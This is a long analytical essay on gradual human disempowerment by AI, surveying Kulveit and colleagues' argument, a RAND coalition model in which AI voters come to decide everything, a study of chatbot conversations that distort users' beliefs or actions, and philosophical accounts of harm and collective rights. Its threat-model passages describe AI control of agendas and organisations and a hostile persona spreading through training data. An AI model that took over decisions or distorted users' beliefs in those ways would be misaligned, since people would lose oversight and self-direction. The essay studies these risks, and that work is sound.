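An agency could meet many of these objections by training beginners and making officials write their own reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would remain even if the AI worked well and nobody plotted to seize power. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but that the systems also serve people because they could not run without human participation. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

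Markets depend on human labour. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells the coffee people like because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, customers lose their wages and, unless governments redistribute a great deal of money, their influence over what businesses produce.

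Even an autocrat needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, most of them without constant coercion. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work arguing that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights. A government that was funded by taxes on AI profits and had automated its offices would have much less to fear from a general strike.

Ideas have always needed people to notice and repeat them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which roughly limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could sustain such a belief without human followers. An early and mostly harmless case is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts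 entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

A loss of human influence in one domain can speed up losses in others. If firms replace many of their workers with AI, the workers might ask the state for protection, but the firms can spend their new profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is good for everyone. If the firms succeed, looser rules let them replace more workers, leaving workers with even less money to fight back.

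The loss of human influence could be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments in a booming economy, while AI systems make most of the decisions that shape it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

It is difficult to find a wrong at any step. A payroll clerk who loses her job to software suffers an individual harm, but the firm was usually entitled to buy the software and might have lost its customers to a rival otherwise. The public's reduced influence over its government is a different loss, which falls on nobody in particular. If the theory is correct, this harm is both accumulative and structural, on the largest scale.

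### The premises and the objections to them

The argument has six premises, and rejecting any of them would weaken it.

1. Societies serve people partly because they need them. The main objection is that states also support people who will never work again, such as the very old, so law and fellow feeling must do part of the job. A defender can answer that pensioners vote, and that the workers who pay for them expect to grow old.
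2. AI will replace people in nearly every role. Past machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to new ones, which is why labour's share of output barely changed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could also do the jobs to which displaced workers would move. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.
3. People whom the economy does not need will lose influence. But votes and property do not vanish along with a job, and citizens could own shares in AI companies or vote themselves an income. The reply is that money to live on is different from a say in how society runs, and that a state which needs nothing from its citizens has little reason to keep honouring their votes.
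4. Where markets and politics already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those results more effectively. An app that profits from compulsive use will get better at causing it. On the other side, regulators and consumer groups can use AI too, though they usually have less money.
5. Losses spread from one domain to another. The objection is that the same connections can slow them down, as when voters who have lost their jobs elect a government that taxes automation.
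6. The total loss would be catastrophic and effectively permanent. A slow process, however, gives people time to notice it and change course, and some philosophers think that a peaceful handover to AI could even be good. Kulveit and colleagues answer that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Labour statistics will gradually show whether the second premise is true. The third is harder to test because no society has yet had prosperous voters whose work was not needed. Oil states come closest, since their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of taxes on work. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, which counts against the premise, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs workers such as nurses and engineers. The premise is therefore plausible but not established, and the conclusion that humanity would permanently lose control is much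 less certain than the claim that people would lose some bargaining power.

### Sudden and slow catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on AI have mostly pictured such a catastrophe as one overwhelming event in which a superintelligent system seizes control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller AI risks build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually class these smaller risks as ethical or social, and none of them looks existential.

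The contrast matters when ranking harms. A regulator who scores voice-cloning fraud, a bungled benefits system and the closure of a local newspaper separately will rate none of them as a threat to civilisation, and may be right about each. But if Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is true, the scores leave out the harms' combined effect. The hypothesis is hard to test in advance because the trouble would begin only beyond a threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold lies or whether it exists. Kulveit and colleagues' version is a little easier to test because it includes predictions about wages, taxes and the share of decisions that people still make.

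### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to measure that share of decisions. The model, published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the matter whenever they agree, and minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member. The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

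For example, on a board of nine that decides by majority, any five members can carry a vote, so the minimal coalitions are the 126 possible groups of five (9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5, divided by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Suppose the board replaces some of its members with AI systems that have full votes.

| Members replaced by AI | Humans left | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
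| 0 | 9 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 105 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 125 | 1 |

Replacing two of nine members with AI removes five-sixths of the groups that could decide without an AI vote. With four replaced, humans still hold a majority, but they must vote unanimously to use it, because a single dissenter can join the four AI members and outvote the rest. After the fifth replacement, people can't decide anything alone. The number of humans falls steadily from nine to four, but most of the all-human groups that could decide are lost early.

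The four remaining humans win whenever at least one of the five AI members sides with them. But if all five are copies of one model and always vote the same way, they act as a single member with five votes and settle every question. This is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

The end state has only one minimal coalition, but that number means little without the coalition's size and membership, which is presumably why the model tracks all three. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, but it includes every juror, so any of them can block a verdict. Under a human dictator, the only minimal coalition is the dictator alone.

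In this model, AI can reduce human control in three ways. People may lose their seats without anyone replacing them, AI systems may gain seats, as they did on the board, or AI may control the agenda. If software picks three of thirty proposals for an all-human board to consider, the board still has 126 all-human coalitions, but its members never learn about the other twenty-seven proposals. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the subtlest of the three.

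He also argued that the end state might be permanent, because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations at once would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend setting a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions and regularly checking whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. The model is clearest for bodies with fixed seats and voting rules. A national economy has neither, so anyone counting its decisive coalitions would first have to settle who decides what, which is much of what the dispute is about.

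### What researchers have measured

The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), was led by researchers at Anthropic and analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that kept the text private. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it anyway, her action does not express her beliefs and values, even though they are intact.

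The team could not see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower. Severe potential was rare, and its most common form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even half that rate would mean 50,000 cases a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, then apparently sent them word for word. A few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

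Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. That trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential. If some of these users were left worse off, they are victims who would not think to complain. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

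Very little can be inferred about whole societies from these data, which cover one company's consumer product, one conversation at a time, and leave out what happens inside firms and ministries. They also measure whether people see the world accurately and live by their values, which is different from having influence over society. An unemployed man may do both while having no influence over the economy, and a president misled by a chatbot still commands an army. Sharma and colleagues recognise this, and describe the loss in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the one they measured. They suggest that the two may be linked. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the work done with AI reflects human values less well, the economy's output would increasingly drift from those values.

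Adding up the conversations does not measure the effect on society either. If chatbots push a million voters in random directions, much of the effect on an election cancels out, but a much weaker push that always went the same way could decide a close election. The study's rates do not distinguish between these cases.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out a different weakness in figures on how many people use AI. Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean a loss of power. A programmer who has AI write all her code may have gained power, because she can now build things she couldn't before. Boudreaux told RAND much the same about himself. He proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. But an official who accepts 99% of recommendations may be approving them without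 scrutiny or may have excellent software.

The forum post suggests sending the official some cases she ought to reject. If a supervisor puts ten bad recommendations among a thousand and the official approves nine of the ten, she is not really deciding. The test would work on one office at a time, and a reply to the post warns that it would mainly catch the failures its designers expect. It would miss an official who spots an error but lets it through because she fears liability for overruling the machine.

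## Harm as being made worse off

Suppose an official approves a bad recommendation that stops a disabled man's benefit payments. How badly this harms him depends on how much worse his life goes than it would have gone if she had rejected the recommendation. The harm is small if his sister supports him until he wins an appeal, but large if he loses his flat.

The counterfactual comparative account makes this comparison the definition of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it for a single event, which is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. (The closest possible world is, roughly, what would have happened otherwise.) Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, state the account in degrees, so that a larger shortfall is a larger harm:

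harm = welfare without the event − welfare with the event.

If the man would have been at 70 on some scale of welfare and is now at 55, losing his payments harms him by 15. A negative result is a benefit. The formula does not include duties, intentions or culprits, so a loss can count as harm even if nobody did anything wrong, but only if someone is worse off than they would have been.

### Two formal versions written for AI

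Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula that an AI system could use when choosing what to do. Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Of every 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 patients alive, so a system that looked only at survival would be indifferent between them. But about ten of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would have. In the formula,

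harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

U is the patient's welfare, and the default is the action used for comparison, here no treatment. The average covers everything that might have happened under the default. Because the formula counts any gain as zero, one patient's gain can't offset another's loss. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the change in expected welfare. Per 100 patients, treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 lives and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10. Richens and colleagues propose that the system maximise welfare minus some multiple of harm, so it would choose treatment 1, which they think doctors also prefer.

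Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An act harms someone if she ends up below that level, and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give the amount as

harm = max(0, min(default, better outcome) − actual outcome).

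In one example, Alice owes a waiter a tip on a $100 meal. The customary tip is $20, but she has only $5 in cash, and she leaves $1. If each dollar counts as one unit of welfare, she harms him by four units, because she could have given at most $5. If she had $30 and left $1, the harm would be 19 units, because the customary $20 is the default and he had no reason to expect more.

The default is meant to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. If a laboratory builds an excellent diagnostic model and keeps it private, then on the plain account it harms every patient the model would have helped. With today's ordinary care as the default, it harms none of them. If the laboratory had promised the model to a hospital that then cancelled its other plans, the default would rise and breaking the promise would count as a harm. Both papers treat this flexibility as an advantage, and neither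 offers a general rule for choosing the default.

### Which world to compare with

Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. A patient dies after such a mistake, and his family compares the outcome with what a human would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results of that policy.

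Whether an AI system counts as harmful can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose radiologists miss 100 of every 1,000 operable tumours, the system misses 60, and the same system after another year of testing would miss 40. Compared with a world without AI, the system catches 40 more tumours, but compared with a world with careful AI, it misses 20 more. The first figure matters to a hospital deciding whether to use AI at all, and the second to one deciding whether to wait. Both are net figures, which can combine harm to some patients with benefit to others. If a radiologist would have spotted 25 of the 60 tumours that the system missed, then the system harmed 25 patients relative to a world without AI and benefited 65 others.

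The two teams disagree about the baseline even in the example of the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who never treats anybody harms nobody. They compare each treatment with every available alternative and take a cure as the default. Treatment 1 then harms 16 patients in 100, because 80% of the 20 who die under it would have survived under treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20 in 100. Richens and colleagues would answer that the default can change with the question. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor withholds it, the doctor's choice should be compared with giving treatment 1.

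That answer suits doctors, who have guidelines, but if the default were always whatever somebody had a duty to do, the account would exclude harms without a duty-bearer by definition, as Smuha's does. The tipping example suggests a different default. American waiters count on tips that no law requires, so the default can be what people could reasonably expect, whether or not anyone owed it to them. Programmers in 2021 could expect to find free public answers to common questions, although no stranger had a duty to write them.

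Expectations adapt, however. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a patient can stay on a drug that keeps him stable or risk an operation that would cure him. Once he is used to life on the drug, they think it reasonable to lower the default to that level, and then keeping him on it does him no harm. A society that treated its institutions the same way would never count a slow loss as a large one. If public knowledge became 2% less reliable every year and people always took the previous year as the default, no year would show a harm of more than 2%, yet after 30 years reliability would have fallen by 45%. Measuring from a fixed date avoids this, but somebody has to choose the date.

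A world without AI also becomes harder to describe as time passes. Han and colleagues extended an earlier trend for Stack Overflow, which is reasonable over three years but would not be over thirty. Peet and Pitcovski argue that there is a problem even for single events. If physics is a matter of chance, as the best theories suggest, then on the standard view of counterfactuals there is no definite fact about how well things would have gone without a given event, and any event might count as anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the only way to avoid this is to ignore untypical ways events might have unfolded. People do ignore these in practice, but it is not obvious what would be typical of a century without AI.

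### When a rival would have done the same

Suppose a company releases a free voice-cloning tool, which leads to fraud and makes people stop trusting recordings. If the company had held back, a rival would have released an identical tool the same day. On the plain account, the release harmed nobody, because everyone would have been just as badly off without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, a form of overdetermination in which one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same effect. Beckers and colleagues give a starker case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems absurd to say the drone did not harm them.

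Their solution is a better definition of causation. To test whether an act caused an outcome, they ask what would have happened without the act, holding some other facts as they actually were. The rival did not release its tool. If we hold that fixed and remove the company's release, nobody has the tool, so the release caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by leaving out any effect the release has through its influence on the rival's decision.

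If both companies actually release the tool on the same day, taking away one company's release still leaves the other's tool on the market. On the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, neither release is then a cause by itself, but the two together are. A defender of the plain account can reach the same conclusion by treating the two releases as one event, since people would have been better off with neither. Neither approach settles how to divide the harm between the companies, which is partly a question about blame.

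The company might also argue that it prevented something worse, because its tool marks every recording as synthetic and its rival's would not have. Beckers and colleagues analyse this kind of defence with a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The car's standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him less than the collision would have. They conclude that the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had warned him. If a warning is included among the options and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Anyone who can name a third option, such as warning banks and telephone companies a few months before the release, can challenge the company's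 defence in the same way.

Holding facts fixed can also make a definition count harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning. If the officer swims out, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he stays on the bank, a second sniper will. He stays, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired and imagine the officer swimming out, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the officer as harming a man he could not have saved. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula fits every case, and that we must first decide which effects of an act matter.

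These disputes are about who did the harm, not how large it was. People who can no longer trust a recording have lost just as much whether one company was ready to release the tool or two were. Someone ranking harms can therefore compare the present with a world in which nobody released the tool, and leave the question of what the other company would have done to whoever has to assign responsibility.

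### Contributions too small to notice

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial by one notch. No single turn raises the electric current enough for the victim to feel a difference, but after a thousand turns he is in agony. As Nefsky explains in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, each torturer can argue that the pain would have been just as bad without his turn. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a public forum can make the same argument about the forum's decline, and so can anyone who adds one unchecked machine-written page to the web.

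In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) replies that such acts usually do matter, because each has a small chance of causing a large loss. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change the order, but a shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to it, or one chicken on average.

Now suppose a forum's owner dismisses a moderator for every 10,000 questions that go to chatbots instead, and that the moderator's work was worth 10,000 units of welfare to readers. The expected cost of taking one question elsewhere is

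1/10,000 × 10,000 units = 1 unit.

If the chatbot's quicker answer is worth 0.4 units to the programmer, his choice does an expected 0.6 units more harm than good. If it is worth three units, the choice does more good than harm, and so does the same choice by a million programmers. It doesn't matter who takes away the ten-thousandth question. If exactly 20,000 questions leave, any one of those programmers could have saved a moderator by staying, but if 24,317 leave, no programmer could have done so alone.

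Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, accepts that thresholds exist but denies that each act's expected effect must equal the average effect. His counterexample is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each purchase has a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, or one shirt on average. But a customer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that this month's total will not land on the threshold. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance of landing there is about 1 in 80 billion, and each purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average.

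Budolfson is right that this depends on facts about supply and demand. If L(n) is the loss when n people act, each successive act adds L(n)/n on average. That average is one person's expected effect only if he is about equally likely to be at any point in the sequence, and Richard's customers are not. *When is inefficacy objectionable (2020)*, a blog post, replies that large buffers undermine the case for acting together as much as the case for acting alone. If 500 customers boycott Richard, he prints as many shirts as before, so together they prevent no more harm than any one of them would alone.

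Buffers also protect a stable institution better than a declining one. A forum with steady traffic and spare moderators resembles Richard's business, and one lost question probably harms its readers very little, if at all. When traffic falls as steeply as Stack Overflow's did, it may pass many thresholds. If nobody can predict the total to within 10,000 questions, the chance that one lost question takes it past a threshold is again about 1 in 10,000. Kagan's sum is therefore a fair estimate during a steep decline, which is when the harm happens.

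Kagan argues that a case like Parfit's torturers is impossible. The case seems to have no threshold, because no single turn of the dial is supposed to make a difference that the victim can feel. Before the first turn, the victim would say that he is not in pain. If no turn changed how he felt, he would have to give the same answer after every turn, up to the thousandth. But by then he is in agony and would say so. At least one turn must therefore make a difference that he can feel, and each torturer risks making that turn.

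Nefsky has objected that this is the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. There may be a stretch of the dial, say from notch 300 to notch 500, where no fact settles whether the victim is in pain. Then no single turn is the one that hurts him. Nye argues that an approach based on expected consequences can be extended to cases where such precise facts are missing. One way would be to assign 1/200 of the onset of pain to each of the 200 notches in that stretch. This division is a choice about how to count rather than a fact about the victim, but it prevents the harm from disappearing.

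The puzzle is less severe for most of the harms attributed to AI. It is hard to believe in a pain that nobody can feel, but an answer can be missing, or a shopper can lose a cent, without anyone noticing. Kagan grants that imperceptible losses may be real for parts of welfare other than pleasure and pain.

Another response, suggested by Parfit, is that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should belong to the set. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) retells one of her cases. Three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One person has a $5 note, one a $10 note and one a quarter. The notes buy three bars, and the quarter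 buys nothing extra. The third person seems to have little reason to put it in, even though doing so would make her part of the group that feeds the hikers. Nefsky concludes that an act must be able to play some real part in the outcome, although she thinks it can do this without making a difference by itself. Nye and colleagues accept the first point, but argue that the strength of a person's reason to help must still be proportional to the expected benefit. Otherwise people could not compare different ways of using their time, such as organising a union or arguing online.

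Kagan shows why sharing the loss out equally, though simpler, fails. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. If we credit each of them with an equal share of five lives, the fifth person could justify staying with the group even if she could have saved somebody else by leaving.

When a company decides whether its chatbot will offer to publish solved problems, its decision affects millions of conversations. It could therefore prevent the whole loss, while a single user could prevent only a tiny chance of one. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar choice about the speed of driverless cars. If a trip at the speed limit has a one in a million chance of a fatal accident and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance, most passengers treat both risks as zero and choose the faster car. For a manufacturer whose cars make 100 million trips, the choice is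 between about 100 fatal accidents and about 50.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

An act that changes who is born raises a more basic problem. Suppose matching software brings together two carriers of an inherited disease, and they have a child who is ill but glad to be alive. Without the software, this child would not exist, so the formula's first term has no value. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit her. One way to make sense of this is to treat not existing as a welfare of zero, but then creating someone harms her only if her life is worse than nothing, and this child's life is not. The same problem affects slow damage to institutions. A citizen living with corrupt courts in 2150 would probably not have been born without the technology that weakened them, so she probably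 could not say that it made her worse off. By the formula, most of the long-run damage would then harm nobody, however bad it was.

### Bad states, and giving up on harm

On a non-comparative account, an event harms someone by putting her in a bad state, whatever state she would have been in otherwise. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, quoted by Richens and colleagues, lists such states as "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". The sick child is in a bad state, so the account can count her as a victim. Seana Shiffrin, who also defends this approach, imagines a rich man who drops gold on an island as a gift and breaks an islander's arm. The islander is much better off overall, but the broken arm still counts as a harm. Shiffrin ties harm to conditions that conflict strongly with what a person would rationally will, which might also cover citizens who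 live comfortably but have no say in how their society runs.

It is hard to say how bad a state must be to count as harm. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, although a person with half a jackpot is not in a bad state. Readers of a slightly less reliable encyclopaedia are not in a bad state either, so a non-comparative account would miss much of the damage to public knowledge until it became severe. But if the threshold is too low, having any child will count as harming it, since everyone falls ill and dies. Non-comparative accounts also need a theory of what it is to cause a bad state, so the overdetermined release and the thousand torturers are problems for them too. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that neither the comparative nor the non-comparative approach is probably true, because both face counterexamples that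 seem fatal.

Bradley drew the more radical conclusion that the concept of harm, which he has called a "Frankensteinian jumble", should be replaced with less problematic ones. According to de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, he considers the counterfactual account the most plausible available but thinks it fails in cases of pre-emption and failing to benefit. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, notes that Bradley sets seven requirements for a theory of harm, including that it fit ordinary judgments about cases. Those judgments mix several things, which may be why no theory fits them all. Without the concept, an investigator of the voice-cloning tool would report separately how much worse people's lives are than in some stated alternative, what caused the difference, and whether anybody broke a duty.

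Legislators could not easily do the same. As Beckers and colleagues point out, the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and regulators have to decide what those words cover. But a ranking of harms needs only the first item in the investigator's report, so little would be lost for that purpose.

The table sets out how each approach deals with the four problems.

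| | Choice of baseline | A rival would have done the same | Contributions too small to notice | The act changes who exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain comparison** | Unsolved | Fails for each company alone, works for both together | Mostly solved by expected effects | Fails for any life worth living |
| **Comparison with a default and a fuller theory of causation** | Makes the choice explicit but does not settle it | Mostly solved, with some false positives | Mostly solved by expected effects | Fails, because there is no better outcome for the same person |
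| **Non-comparative account** | Avoided, but someone must decide which states are bad | Solved only with a suitable theory of causation | Unsolved for single acts | Solved, if the line for a bad state is not too low |
| **No concept of harm** | Unsolved, though the baseline must be stated | Solved by reporting loss and cause separately | Still needs expected effects | Solved, if an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone |

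None of these approaches settles which baseline to use, and the choice can reverse a result. Changing the baseline turned the tumour system's 40 extra detections into 20 extra misses. Anyone who ranks such harms should therefore give a figure for each plausible baseline. If a harm ranks high against a world without AI but low against a world with carefully developed AI, more careful development would not have prevented most of it.

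## Whether anyone has a right to a shared good

Measuring how much worse off people are does not settle whether anybody owed them something better. An established baker who loses his customers to a rival has no claim against the rival. If people likewise have no claim when their courts decay or their encyclopaedias become less reliable, these losses will score zero in a ranking that counts only rights violations. The sceptical argument that they have no claim has three premises.

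1. A person has a right to something only if her own interest in it is weighty enough to put someone else under a duty.
2. No single person's interest in a shared good is that weighty.
3. A claim-right needs an identified duty-bearer, and damage to a shared good usually has none.

If all three premises are true, degrading a shared good violates nobody's right. The first two imply that nobody holds such a right, and the third implies that nobody owes the corresponding duty. Either conclusion is enough for the sceptic, so a defender of such rights has to refute both. Even if the argument succeeds, degrading the good may still be wrong, because people can have duties that they owe to nobody in particular.

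### What a right does for its holder

Hohfeld's scheme describes the form of a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a right's function, which is what the right does for the person who holds it. Philosophers disagree much more about function than about form.

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. A lender can insist on repayment or forgive the debt, and this choice makes the right hers. A town's duty to run honest courts protects all its residents. If one resident could waive it, she would give away her neighbours' protection along with her own. If she can't, she does not control the duty and so has no right to its performance. The residents might control it together, but only if they have some way of deciding as a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the philosopher Adina Preda,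 who accepts the will theory, concludes that the only groups that can hold rights are organised ones with procedures for making decisions. On this view, a university could hold a right, but the millions of strangers who read an encyclopaedia could not hold one as a group.

The will theory supports the sceptic, but it also implies, implausibly, that a baby has no right to be fed, because a baby controls nobody's duties.

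On the interest theory, the baby has a right because its interest in food is reason enough to put its parents under a duty. The sceptic's first premise comes from Joseph Raz's version, the most influential, but Raz does not hold that the holder's interest must be the only justification for a right. In *Rights and Politics*, Raz (1995) calls it a fallacy to think that concern for the holder justifies every important right. The rights that go with a judge's office are ultimately justified because they serve the community. Similarly, a journalist's right to keep her sources secret is supported by the public's interest in hearing from those sources as well as by her own interest. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, would not call such a right individualistically justified, because he reserves that label for rights that rest on some important feature of the holder.

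So the first premise is too strict, even for interest theorists. But rights of this kind protect a shared good only from attacks on the people who hold those rights. If the police seize a journalist's notes, they violate her right and also damage public knowledge. If her newspaper closes because its readers now get AI summaries instead, the damage to public knowledge may be greater, but nobody has violated her right.

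### Adding up small interests

The encyclopaedia entry on group rights describes a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. Each pedestrian would benefit from a network of walkways, but one person's interest could hardly oblige the city to build it. Suppose the network costs $10 million and is worth $150 to each of 100,000 pedestrians. A $150 benefit to one person is no reason to spend $10 million, but the combined benefit of $15 million may be. The pedestrians might then jointly hold a right to the network that none of them holds individually.

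Raz sets three conditions for such a collective right. Human interests must justify the duty, people must have those interests in a public good as members of a group, and no single member's interest may be enough to justify the duty. The second premise of the sceptical argument is one of these conditions, so it is no objection to a collective right. Programmers who want a public record of solved problems, or patients who want rare side effects to stay in the literature, could meet the conditions if enough of them would benefit.

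It is hard to say when small interests can be added together to support a right. The pricing software that takes a cent from each of a billion purchases also sets back a ten-million-dollar interest, but it would be strange if the shoppers had a right that no single shopper's loss could support. Rights are also supposed to protect one person against the combined convenience of many. If small interests can add up to a right, ten million taxpayers might acquire a right to cheap automated courts, which would compete with one defendant's right to a judge who can explain the verdict. Raz accepts that numbers affect both whether a group has a right and how much weight that right has. Other theorists are less comfortable with this, although it is hard to deny that the size of a linguistic minority affects its claim to public services in its own language.

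A right that exists because enough small interests add up doesn't make harms easier to rank. Weighing the right is no easier than weighing the interests themselves, and someone must still add them up.

### Goods that people enjoy only together

Jeremy Waldron objects to individual rights to communal goods, however large anyone's interest in them may be. *Can communal goods be human rights?* (online since 2009) examines a "new generation" of human rights, including claims to peace and a healthy environment. His best-known example of a communal good is the conviviality of a party. No guest can take home a portion of it, so in his view its worth belongs to the guests together, and no individual's benefit, considered alone, could be the basis for a right to it.

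Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, replies that this confuses the thing that is convivial, the party, with the people who benefit from it, the guests. People can each benefit enormously from something that none of them could enjoy alone.

Marmor also distinguishes three ways in which a good can involve other people. Collective goods take many people to produce. Public goods, such as street lighting, are ones that many people can use without leaving less for others. Common goods, such as a party or a national culture, are ones that people can enjoy only in company. A good can belong to more than one class. An encyclopaedia is both collective and public, since thousands of people write it and millions can read it at once, but a person reading alone still gets the full benefit of an article. In that respect it resembles clean air, which Marmor thinks individuals can have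 a right to. A public debate in which people argue from the same facts is a common good, because knowing the facts is of little use if everyone else is arguing from different ones.

Some harms attributed to AI therefore fit the idea of an individual right more easily than others. When a rare side effect drops out of the literature, each patient who needed to know about it loses information she could have used alone, so there is no conceptual obstacle to her having a right to it. But part of what people lose when they stop trusting recordings in general is a benefit they had only because others trusted recordings too.

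Marmor's own objection to rights to common goods is moral. People can enjoy such goods only if those around them share certain values, so a right to one would give others a duty to hold those values, and a liberal society should not impose that duty. On this view, a state could require companies to label synthetic recordings, but nobody could have a right that other citizens care whether a recording is real.

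He makes an exception where a principle of fair distribution applies to the good, in which case each person has a right to a share of it. An equal vote is a natural example, but a right to one may give little protection against gradual disempowerment. If elected officials come to decide less and AI systems more, every vote loses influence at the same rate. Each citizen's share remains equal, so no one can complain that this right has been violated.

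Denise Réaume answers the worry about forcing people to take part by arguing that only groups can have rights to goods like the party, which she calls participatory goods. These rights forbid outsiders to interfere and may require them to provide some support, but they do not oblige the group's own members to join in. Applied to an online forum for programmers, her view separates two cases that look alike in the traffic figures. A company that flooded the forum with unchecked machine-written answers would be interfering from outside. Programmers taking their questions to a chatbot is the better-documented cause of decline, but on her view it violates no right, because they are members who have stopped participating and the others have no claim that they continue.

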